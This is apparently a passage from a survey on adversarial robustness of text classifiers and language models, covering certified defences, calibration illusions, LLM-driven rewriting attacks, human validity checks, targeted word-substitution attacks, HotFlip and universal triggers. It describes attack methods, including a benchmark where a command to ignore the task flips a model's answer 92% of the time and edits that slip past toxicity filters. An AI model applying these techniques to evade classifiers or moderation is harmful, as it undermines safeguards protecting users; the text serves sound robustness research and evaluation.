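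On IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues' method, SAFER, certified 87.35% of the test texts with a smoothed BERT, even when the attacker may replace every word. An unsmoothed BERT had an accuracy of 91% on the original texts but only 20.1% under TextFooler. Together, these results suggest that the defence works, but some of TextFooler's replacements may fall outside SAFER's guarantee. SAFER's table of replacements lists only words with a similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler by default accepts 0.7 in a similar embedding space.

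Results vary a lot between tasks. With a convolutional network, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.16% on IMDB but only 24.92% on Amazon reviews, where interval methods had reached 14.00%. Results also depend on the size of the random sets. With 20 words per set, the network's clean accuracy on IMDB was 88.47% and its certified accuracy was 65.58%. With 1,000 words, both were around 66%, because the random versions had lost too much of the original text. Smoothing can also make a classifier less responsive to real changes of meaning.

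Recent work has extended the method to large language models. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) certified ChatGPT-3.5's classifications using only queries to the model. Their program masks random words, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards versions whose meaning falls outside the main cluster, and takes a majority vote of the model's labels for the rest. This gives a *certified radius*, the number of words an attacker can change without changing the label. Over 2,000 texts from each dataset, the average radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentences and 3.51 for news items, compared with 1.38 and 3.08 for the best earlier method they tested.

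These radii apply to a shortened text, because a language model first removes the words it rates as unimportant. The proof also includes a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reflects how stable the model's answer remains after the gaps are filled. Suppose the program keeps two words of a ten-word text and masks the other eight. An attacker who changes two words has a 38% chance of changing at least one of the words kept. To certify a two-label classifier against such a change, 88% of the votes are needed with γ = 1, but only 69% with γ = 0.5. A lower γ gives a larger radius, but the guarantee holds only if the model is that stable.

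Wang, Jin and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, a smaller language model, protected by their defence. TextBugger, an attack that mostly misspells important words, succeeded on 41.3% of the film-review sentences and 29.8% of the news items. Because the certificates are for ChatGPT-3.5 and the attacks are on Vicuna, the two sets of figures do not give both lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either model.

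Robustness figures are sometimes called "certified" when they are not lower bounds on accuracy under attack. Bouri and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 90.7%. They prove limits on how far the network's output can move, but the 90.7% is the share of texts the model still classified correctly under one particular attack. A different word-substitution attack in the same experiment left accuracy at 88.6%, so 90.7% is not a lower bound for word substitutions in general.

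### When overconfidence hides the failures

A model can appear robust because something in its output interferes with the attack. Most score-based attacks use small changes in probability to guide their search, as TextFooler does when it ranks words. If the probabilities stop changing, they can't guide the search.

The restaurant classifier shows how easily this can happen. Suppose its owner multiplies all its scores by 200 before the softmax step. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither do the predictions. But the probability of "negative" for "The meal was dreadful" rises from 0.93 to a number that a computer rounds to 1. Deleting "dreadful" used to lower the probability to 0.41, but now lowers it only to about 0.999999998, which standard single-precision arithmetic also rounds to 1. Every word in the comment therefore appears to have an importance of zero. The classifier still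 labels "The meal was dire" as neutral, as it did before. In a comment this short, an attack would find "dire" anyway, but in a long review that needs five replacements, it cannot distinguish a useful first replacement from a useless one.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8. Dividing the model's scores by a number called the *temperature* changes its confidence but not the labels it predicts. A temperature far below 1 makes the model extremely overconfident, one far above 1 makes it extremely unsure, and either can disrupt an attack.

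They used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on film-review sentences. Lowering the temperature raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the model made exactly the same predictions as before. The same thing happened by accident during *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust. One such method, DDi, gave an accuracy of 56.5% under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues traced most of this to a step that rescales the gradients during training and leaves the model almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions. When they added that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, the model also seemed to become robust.

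To expose the illusion, the attacker rescales the model's scores again, using the temperature at which its probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts, and runs the attack on the rescaled copy. The copy predicts the same label as the original for every text, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler after recalibration |
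|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | not needed |
| Same model, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Fitting the labels did not work as well for the underconfident model. Searching directly for the temperature that made a trial attack most effective brought the model's accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%. Both remedies require the model's raw scores, and the second requires many more queries, which the owner of a commercial service might notice.

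Some robustness remained after recalibration. Training at a very high temperature pushes the scores for different labels further apart within the model itself. This raised the recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The 8-point gain is much smaller than the apparent gain of more than 36 points from overconfidence alone. Raina and colleagues recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness evaluation. A certificate like SAFER's doesn't need this precaution, because it is computed from counts of predicted labels, not from confidence.

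### Measurements on language models

Large language models have made the older attacks look weak. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and false political statements. The researchers attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly. One of the attacks, PromptAttack (2023), uses fixed instructions to make a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. The new attack, Dynamic Deceptor, adapts to each text. One language model explains why the victim model chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A further model checks that the meaning is close enough to the original. The attack has access only to the victim's label and can use up to eight rounds of feedback to improve.

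| Texts, with GPT-4o as the victim | PromptAttack | Dynamic Deceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 51.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| False political statements | 1.2% | 65.5% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost perfectly robust. The gap was wider on Llama-3-70B, with at most 1.1% for PromptAttack and between 61.3% and 100% for Dynamic Deceptor. The attack on GPT-4o cost about seven cents per text, so expense is not much of an obstacle. The main weakness of these figures is that a language model judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. When Llama was the judge, it gave high similarity scores to rewrites from a simpler version of the attack that kept only fragments of the original.

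*JevAdvBench* (2026) measures robustness in a more controlled way, using a typed decision model called Jev. It contains 862 questions with fixed answers and uses twelve kinds of attack. The attacker can see Jev's probabilities but not its internals, and has a set number of queries per question. For most attacks, a language model proposes edits, gets feedback on how far each one moved Jev's decision, and tries again.

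Jev does not always give the same answer to the same request, a problem that older classifiers did not have. It gave 4 wrong answers out of 2,388 (0.17%) on unedited questions that it had passed in an earlier check. This error rate is the *noise floor*. An attack may send over 1,000 queries for one question. If every query had an independent 0.17% chance of a wrong answer, an attack with 1,024 queries would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one, even if its edits had no effect. The benchmark therefore takes the best edit from the search and sends the original and edited questions three more times each. An attack counts as a success only if at least two of the three answers to the original are right and at least two of the three answers to the edited version are wrong. Language models first review the edits and remove any that change the correct answer.

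| Edit | Query budget per question | Attack success rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 128 | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 64 | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 9.1% |
| Character edits | 1,024 | 24.1% |
| Someone else's opinion about the answer | 96 | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background | 96 | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 96 | 77.2% |
| Command to ignore the task | 96 | 92.0% |

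The classic edits have little effect on Jev. Character edits are a partial exception, but their successes took a median of 578 queries. Added text is far more effective. Much of the research since TextFooler has used only synonyms, and an evaluator who did the same would have missed Jev's main weakness. Across all twelve attacks, the success rate was 46.3%, but for 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one attack flipped the answer. Jev's accuracy therefore falls from 92.9% on clean text to about 8% in the worst case.

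The amount of searching made a large difference here too. On a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the attacker's first proposed edit succeeded 13.1% of the time, while the full search succeeded 43.2% of the time. For character edits, synonyms and paraphrases together, the first proposed edit succeeded only 0.8% of the time.

*JevAdvBench* then tested eight open models on the edits found against Jev, without any further search, so the edits work like a fixed test set for those models. Success rates ranged from 34.0% to 51.7%, compared with 46.3% for Jev. Character edits flipped 24.1% of Jev's decisions and between 6.7% and 12.7% of the other models'. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking Jev against the open models, because only Jev faced a search of up to 1,024 queries aimed at its own mistakes. The open models' figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, and a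 fresh search against them might reverse the order.

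## Whether the altered text keeps its true label

Most robustness figures are valid only if the attack's edits leave the true label unchanged, which the attack program cannot check. *From Insight to Exploit* includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial example, which must preserve the original meaning. If the label has changed, the model's new answer may be right, and counting the attack as a success is a measurement error. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from attacks on toxicity detectors. One attack took the sentence "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" and replaced "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks". The detector correctly stopped flagging the sentence as toxic.

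Errors like this can change a robustness figure substantially. Suppose again that a classifier labels 860 of 1,000 film reviews correctly and an attack flips 745 of those predictions. If a fifth of the 745 altered reviews have a new true label, only 596 of the flips are mistakes. The attack success rate drops from 86.6% to 69.3%, and the accuracy under attack rises from 11.5% to 26.4%.

The 11.5% figure is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of the answers counted as failures were right. The 26.4% figure is an upper bound, but it may be loose. Most attacks stop at the first flip, so a longer search might have found valid edits for the other 149 reviews.

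### How people rated two well-known attacks

Morris and colleagues tested whether two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve the meaning of film reviews and Yelp reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful adversarial texts and had ten people rate each one. The raters saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set 4 ("agree") as the minimum average, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

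Earlier studies had reported better results, partly because raters were often asked how *similar* the two texts were. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Even with the clearer question, only about five of the ten raters, on average, chose the most popular answer.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with the program LanguageTool. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Some were errors that people rarely make. For example, it flagged "a" before a plural word, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the original text and 294 times in the altered text.

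The team also showed people a mix of real film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, and asked them which were which. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### TFAdjusted and the cost of stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tunes the constraints to human judgement. They asked people to rate word pairs and whole texts at various levels of similarity, and chose thresholds at which the raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The thresholds were cosine similarities of 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new text. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

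| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

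Under the new constraints, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate on film-review sentences would have been 52.9% instead of 10.6%, while dropping the grammar check changed the rate by only one percentage point. GeneticAttack's slower search succeeded more often than TextFooler's under both the old and new constraints, with rates of 12.0% and 10.6% under the new ones.

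The experiment by Morris and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks once the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. A threshold strict enough to exclude most bad edits also excludes good ones, so TFAdjusted searches a much smaller set of perturbations. When it fails, the model might still be fooled by valid edits that were left out.

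In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) instead ran TextFooler with loose constraints and discarded the bad examples afterwards. Five people checked 100 successful texts from each dataset. On film-review sentences, the attack's success rate against RoBERTa was 96.4% before the check and 41.5% after it. The second figure is about four times TFAdjusted's rate against BERT, a different model. On Yelp reviews, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so people rejected about 92% of the supposed successes. The paper's headline claim is that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, which is less than the share rejected on Yelp.

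When they replaced TextFooler's similarity filter with one of their own, 61.4% of the attacks on film-review sentences produced an edit that fooled the model and passed the human check. This figure may be somewhat too high, because they asked people whether the two texts had a "similar meaning", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues had warned about.

Invalid examples can also harm a model trained on them, because they keep the old label. When Morris and colleagues added adversarial texts to BERT's training set, 7,382 examples from TextFooler slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while 825 from TFAdjusted slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

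### Why similarity scores miss reversals of meaning

Herel and colleagues tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses in its similarity filter, on three sentences. "This movie is so good" had a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

They trace the problem to the training of such encoders, much of which consists of predicting missing words or neighbouring sentences from context. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so the encoder gives them similar embeddings. Their own encoder averages the outputs of seven classifiers trained on labelled data for tasks such as recognising emotions and rating Yelp reviews. "Good" and "bad" have opposite labels in some of that data. The encoder scores the first pair at 0.63 and the second at 0.95. An encoder like this works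 best when its training labels resemble those of the task under attack.

TextFooler has some protection against antonyms because it takes its replacements from word embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart. Other attacks get their replacements from a *masked language model*, which is trained to fill gaps in a text. Both "delicious" and "disgusting" fit the gap in "The food was ___", so a replacement that fits the sentence can still reverse its true label.

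The damage is greater when an attack uses a similarity score to choose its output. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions, so that it can also delete words. The extended attack collects several successful versions of a text and keeps the one that scores highest on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity. On a fact-checking task, it fooled a RoBERTa classifier almost every time, with an average similarity score of 0.84 out of 1.

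Human judges in a shared competition then examined a sample of the attack's output, almost all of it aimed at that classifier. They found 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% made no sense. This was the worst result in that round of the competition. Fazla and colleagues suspect that antonyms caused many of the changes in meaning and deleted words caused much of the nonsense.

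### When the meaning changes but the label does not

Measuring robustness requires the altered text to keep its true label, which is a weaker requirement than keeping its meaning. Changing "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike" alters what a review says, but the review can still be favourable. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) list meaning, readability and label as separate things that a small edit can damage.

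In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Each participant saw only one version of a text at this stage.

| Attack | Texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
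| SememePSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| GeneticAttack, faster version | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% |

People gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks can account for only about 17 of the 28 points of error. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, which all take replacements from a masked language model, are among the four worst attacks. An accuracy of 55.4% is not far above guessing, since there are only two labels.

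TextFooler's score is statistically indistinguishable from that of unaltered reviews. Together with the 3.28 that Morris and colleagues measured, this suggests that TextFooler often changes what a review says but seldom changes whether it is favourable. Its success rates on short reviews are therefore more trustworthy than the meaning ratings imply. This reasoning does not apply to fact-checking, where changing one name or date can make a true statement false.

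Limiting the number of edits makes the text look less suspicious, but in these data the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label.

It is also possible that valid word swaps are hard to find. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by asking 43 people to attack a RoBERTa classifier by hand. The participants could replace words in a film review but not add or delete any, and they saw the classifier's response after each change. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Other people then rated the sentiment of these altered reviews and of the versions that four attack programs produced from the same 170 reviews. The second-to-last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

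| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Success with sentiment kept | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| GeneticAttack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer queries but kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs. Live feedback may have led people to stray from the instructions, since changing what a review says is an easy way to move the classifier's score. The percentages slightly overstate how well every attacker kept the sentiment, because the analysis leaves out 80 texts that raters placed exactly midway between negative and positive.

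BAE kept the label much more often here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, and the length of the texts is a likely reason. A long review can keep its label even when an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence. In a review that called a film one of the dullest ever, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", but raters still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment score.

The most quoted figure on invalid examples comes from Adversarial GLUE, in which Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the examples their attacks generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But in their breakdown, automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool all three surrogate models or for changing too many words. Neither reason shows that an example is invalid.

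Five annotators labelled each example that remained. The team rejected 30–40% of these examples because fewer than four annotators agreed on a label, and another 20–30% because the majority chose a different label from the original. Before these rejections, agreement on the sentiment task was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

The rejection rate may not hold for attacks in general, because the annotators saw only examples that had fooled three models at once. One reason three models might all change their answer is that the correct answer has changed.

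### Language models as judges of validity

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. Zhu and colleagues ran almost 937,000 altered texts from attacks on toxicity detectors through several automatic filters, and people checked a sample of 200 texts at each stage. They judged 88.5% of the sampled texts to be still toxic before filtering, and 88.0% after the filters had removed duplicates, ungrammatical texts and unnatural texts, so the texts that read well were no more likely to have kept their label.

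The last filter kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. One was Mistral-7B, a general language model prompted with five examples, and the other was a version of RoBERTa trained on 3,200 human judgements. Mistral was right only 76% of the time, while RoBERTa did much better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 94%. The filter raised the toxic share to 94.2% but removed a third of the remaining texts. These percentages imply that about three-quarters of the removed texts were in fact toxic, although samples of 200 allow only a rough estimate. Because the two models are also classifying toxicity, an edit that fools the classifier under attack may fool them too, so a filter of this kind could discard some of the most effective valid attacks.

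Newer models appear to agree with people better when they compare two texts. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is about rewordings that make a model state falsehoods, but an attack on a classifier needs the same validity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether each reworded text was equivalent to the original, and two people did the same for 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. By this measure, the model was as good a judge as a second person, but people do not agree closely on the task either.

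A judge that does well on ordinary text may still fail on the output of an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this for language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. High scores on standard test data did not carry over to answers produced under attack, and individual judges' scores were not consistently related to human ratings. Judging harm differs from judging whether a label still holds, but in both cases the attacks produce text unlike the data used to validate the judge. A human check on a sample of the attack's own output, as in the hallucination study, is therefore better evidence than a good score on a standard benchmark.

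### When unnatural text is still useful

Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. The researchers argue that such adversarial texts pose little threat where people read them, because a fake news story, for example, has to convince its readers as well as get past a filter. But they say that the right criteria depend on the system and the attacker, and that human judgement matters less when no person is involved.

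Preserving the label matters more than keeping the text natural. If a model misclassifies an awkward text that has kept its true label, it has still made a mistake, and some attackers do not need natural text. A text whose label has changed is usually useless to an attacker also. Someone who wanted to insult Seattle's politicians gains nothing by calling them capable geeks, even though the filter now lets the comment through.

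Unnatural text can also help diagnose a classifier's behavior. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. Hardly any reviewer would write the second version, so the result is weak evidence of how BERT would handle real reviews. But it suggests that BERT's positive prediction depended heavily on the word "great". A researcher can test this by trying other replacements.

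## Forcing a wrong label or a chosen one

A robustness measurement counts the texts whose labels an attack fails to change. An attacker who wants to force an output is trying to change the label of a particular text, and may also want a specific label in its place. Requiring a specific label changes the quantity the attacker tries to maximise during the search, and usually makes the attack harder.

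### What each search maximises

A search that can see probabilities usually tries to maximise the same scores that TextAttack uses. If y is the true label, k the chosen label and P the victim model's probability, they are:

untargeted: 1 − P(y | x′)

targeted: P(k | x′)

With two labels, the probabilities add up to one, so the two scores are equal. With three or more, any probability taken from y can go to any of the other labels, so the two searches may rank edits differently. In the restaurant example, an untargeted search ranks "lousy" above "dire", but an attacker who wants "neutral" should choose "dire", which gives that label a probability of 0.41, against 0.30 for "lousy".

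A model that returns the target label k has not returned the correct label y, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The reverse is not true, since "lousy" produces a wrong label but not the target, "neutral". If both attacks use the same texts and perturbation set, and neither search misses a successful perturbation, the targeted success rate can't exceed the untargeted one. Real searches do miss some, so published targeted rates are sometimes higher.

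### Turning an untargeted attack into a targeted one

An attack needs very little change to switch between forcing any wrong label and forcing a chosen one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, introduced BU-SPO, a black-box attack that relies on the model's probabilities and replaces words with substitutes from two lexical databases, WordNet and HowNet. It treats common two-word phrases as units, so "New York" can become "Empire State" but not "Fresh York".

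For each word or phrase, BU-SPO selects the substitute that most lowers the probability of the true label. It tries each of these replacements alone. If none changes the predicted label, it keeps the most effective one and tries adding each of the others, repeating this until the label changes or it has made 20 replacements. TextFooler ranks the words once at the start, whereas BU-SPO chooses each new replacement based on those already made.

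Yang and colleagues make three changes to aim the attack at a chosen label:

1. **The stopping test.** The untargeted attack stops when the prediction differs from the original one. The targeted attack stops only when the prediction is k.
2. **The scoring of edits.** The untargeted score is the fall in the true label's probability, P(y | x) − P(y | x′). The targeted score is the rise in the chosen label's probability, P(k | x′) − P(k | x). This score decides both which substitute to keep for each word and which word to replace next.
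3. **The source of substitutes.** Names of people, places and organisations get an extra candidate of the same type. In the untargeted attack, this is the most frequent name that doesn't occur in texts with the true label. In the targeted attack, it is the most frequent name in texts with label k.

The third change is risky. If the target is "sports" and the search replaces a bank's name with a football club's, the article may actually become a sports story. The attacker would then get the chosen label without causing a classification error. Yang and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can miss a change like this.

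### What a chosen label costs

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, ran several attacks, both untargeted and targeted, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For the untargeted attacks on BERT, they used all 2,433 correctly classified test pairs within their length limits. An attack that changed more than 25% of the words counted as a failure.

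Their own attack, HydraText, treats all texts that fool the model as equally successful. It ranks these first by how few words were changed, then by how similar they are to the original. At each step it can replace a word, restore an original word, or exchange one substitute for another, so it can undo a bad choice. If the attacker sees only labels and so has no probability to maximise, HydraText uses the number of changed words as a rough guide, because texts with more changes tend to be closer to the boundary between labels.

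The table compares these results with those of BU-SPOF, a version of BU-SPO that picks the text most similar to the original when several edits succeed. The BU-SPOF rows cover news stories on four topics, and each range gives the lowest and highest results among the four target topics.

| Attack and victim | Success: any wrong label | Success: chosen label | Edits: any wrong label | Edits: chosen label | Queries: any wrong label | Queries: chosen label |
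|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraText, BERT | 92.2% | 73.9% | 10.3% of words | 11.8% of words | 125 | 244 |
| SememePSO, BERT | 91.9% | 72.8% | 11.3% of words | 11.8% of words | 141 | 446 |
| TextFooler, BERT | 88.9% | 56.0% | 11.1% of words | 11.7% of words | 69 | 120 |
| PWWS, BERT | 54.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% of words | 11.4% of words | 17 | 18 |
| HydraText, BERT, labels only | 94.9% | 82.6% | 9.9% of words | 11.7% of words | 481 | 2,681 |
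| BU-SPOF, word-level CNN | 93.4% | 91.1–95.6% | 4.2 words | 3.6–5.5 words | not reported | not reported |
| BU-SPOF, LSTM | 89.1% | 88.8–91.3% | 5.7 words | 4.6–5.4 words | not reported | not reported |
| BU-SPOF, character-level CNN | 91.5% | 66.0–96.1% | 3.6 words | 2.8–9.1 words | not reported | not reported |

On SNLI, requiring a chosen label instead of any wrong one lowers HydraText's success rate by 18 percentage points and TextFooler's by 33. The share of words changed hardly rises. The number of queries roughly doubles for HydraText when it has access to the classifier's probabilities, and rises more than fivefold when it has only the labels. HydraText has a higher success rate with labels only, but Liu and colleagues used a different source of substitutes in that setting, so the result doesn't show that hiding the probabilities helps an attacker.

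The gap also depends on how they chose the targets. The target was contradiction for entailment pairs, entailment for contradiction pairs, and one of those two at random for neutral pairs. "Neutral" was never the target, although it lies between the other two in meaning and may be the easiest wrong label to reach, so other targets might have produced a smaller gap.

In the BU-SPOF results, requiring a chosen label does not consistently lower the success rate. The targeted rate is higher than the untargeted one in six of the twelve combinations of model and target. Complete searches over the same texts and edits could not produce this result, but the greedy search can miss successes, and the two versions draw names from different sources. The individual texts may differ as well. These figures are therefore better for comparing targets than for estimating how much harder it is to force a chosen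 label. Against the character-level network, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time when the target was science and technology and 66.0% when it was world news.

Some of the successes in the table are probably invalid because the edit changed the true label. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to label film-review sentences altered by the untargeted HydraText, and 77.8% of the sentences had kept their original sentiment.

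### Estimating the effect of a swap from the gradient

Black-box attacks use a query for every edit they test. With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effects of all possible single swaps from one gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) developed this method for classifiers that read text character by character.

Such a classifier receives each position in the text as a row of slots, one for every character in the alphabet. The slot for the character that is present contains 1, and the others contain 0. Replacing character a with character b changes a's slot from 1 to 0 and b's slot from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's error J rises with the value in each slot, so the estimated effect of the swap is

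change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two slots at that position. If the rates are 0.2 for a and 1.1 for b, the swap should raise the error by about 0.9. HotFlip picks the swap with the largest estimated rise. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the error as if k were the correct label, and picks the swap that lowers it most.

A text of 200 characters with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single swaps. Testing them all would take one query each, while HotFlip estimates their effects with one forward pass and one backward pass. These estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a swap is a full step from 0 to 1. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each swap and develops several partly edited versions in parallel (ten in the main experiment). It treats insertions and deletions as a series of swaps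 that shift the remaining characters along.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news-topic classifier. The attack made the classifier assign a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the texts. When the required confidence was only 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. People identified the topics with a median accuracy of 85.7% on altered texts and 87.5% on originals, so most of the edits seem to have preserved the true label.

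The formula also works for words, with one slot for every word in the vocabulary. But the swap with the largest effect may be "good" to "bad", which changes the true label of a review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required each new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the old one, and they did not replace common words. With these limits, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the correctly classified film-review sentences. This is weak evidence that the classifier was robust, because TextFooler succeeded on most film-review sentences by changing about one word in six.

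### One phrase for many texts

An attacker can also look for a phrase that forces the same label on almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a version of HotFlip's estimate to find such phrases, which they named *universal triggers*. The search looks for the trigger t that minimises

average over texts x of L(k, f(t; x)),

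where L is the model's error if k is treated as the correct label, and t; x is the text with the trigger in front.

The search starts with a placeholder, such as "the" repeated three times, in front of every text in a batch. It uses the gradient averaged over the batch to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word at each position in the placeholder. It then tests the most promising candidates on the batch, keeps the best, and repeats with new batches. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers on one set of texts and measured their effect on another. Once someone has found a trigger, others can use it without any access to the model.

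Wallace and colleagues kept sentiment words out of their triggers for sentiment analysis, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial way to change its predicted label. One three-word trigger reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

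Most of these triggers were nonsense that a reader would notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported successful triggers that looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same goal for sentiment analysis and also uses the triggers to retrain models.

On SNLI, adding one word in front of the second sentence was enough to move predictions to a chosen label. The table gives results for one of the models that Wallace and colleagues used to build the triggers. Each row shows the word that moved the most predictions to the label in the second column.

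| True label | Label forced | Share with that prediction before | Share with that prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 8.6% | 91.5% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 10.1% | 36.0% |

The triggers also worked on a third model that was not used in the search. Each of the five best words cut its accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 1.0% or less. But the triggers gave only partial control over the label, because they rarely moved neutral or contradiction pairs to "entailment" and mostly left the label of contradiction pairs unchanged.

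The training data explains much of this pattern. Wallace and colleagues measured the association between each word and each label with *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

This is zero if a word is as common with a label as it is overall, and positive if it is more common with that label. The best trigger for "contradiction" was a negative word, the one most strongly associated with that label in the dataset. Most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for their target labels.

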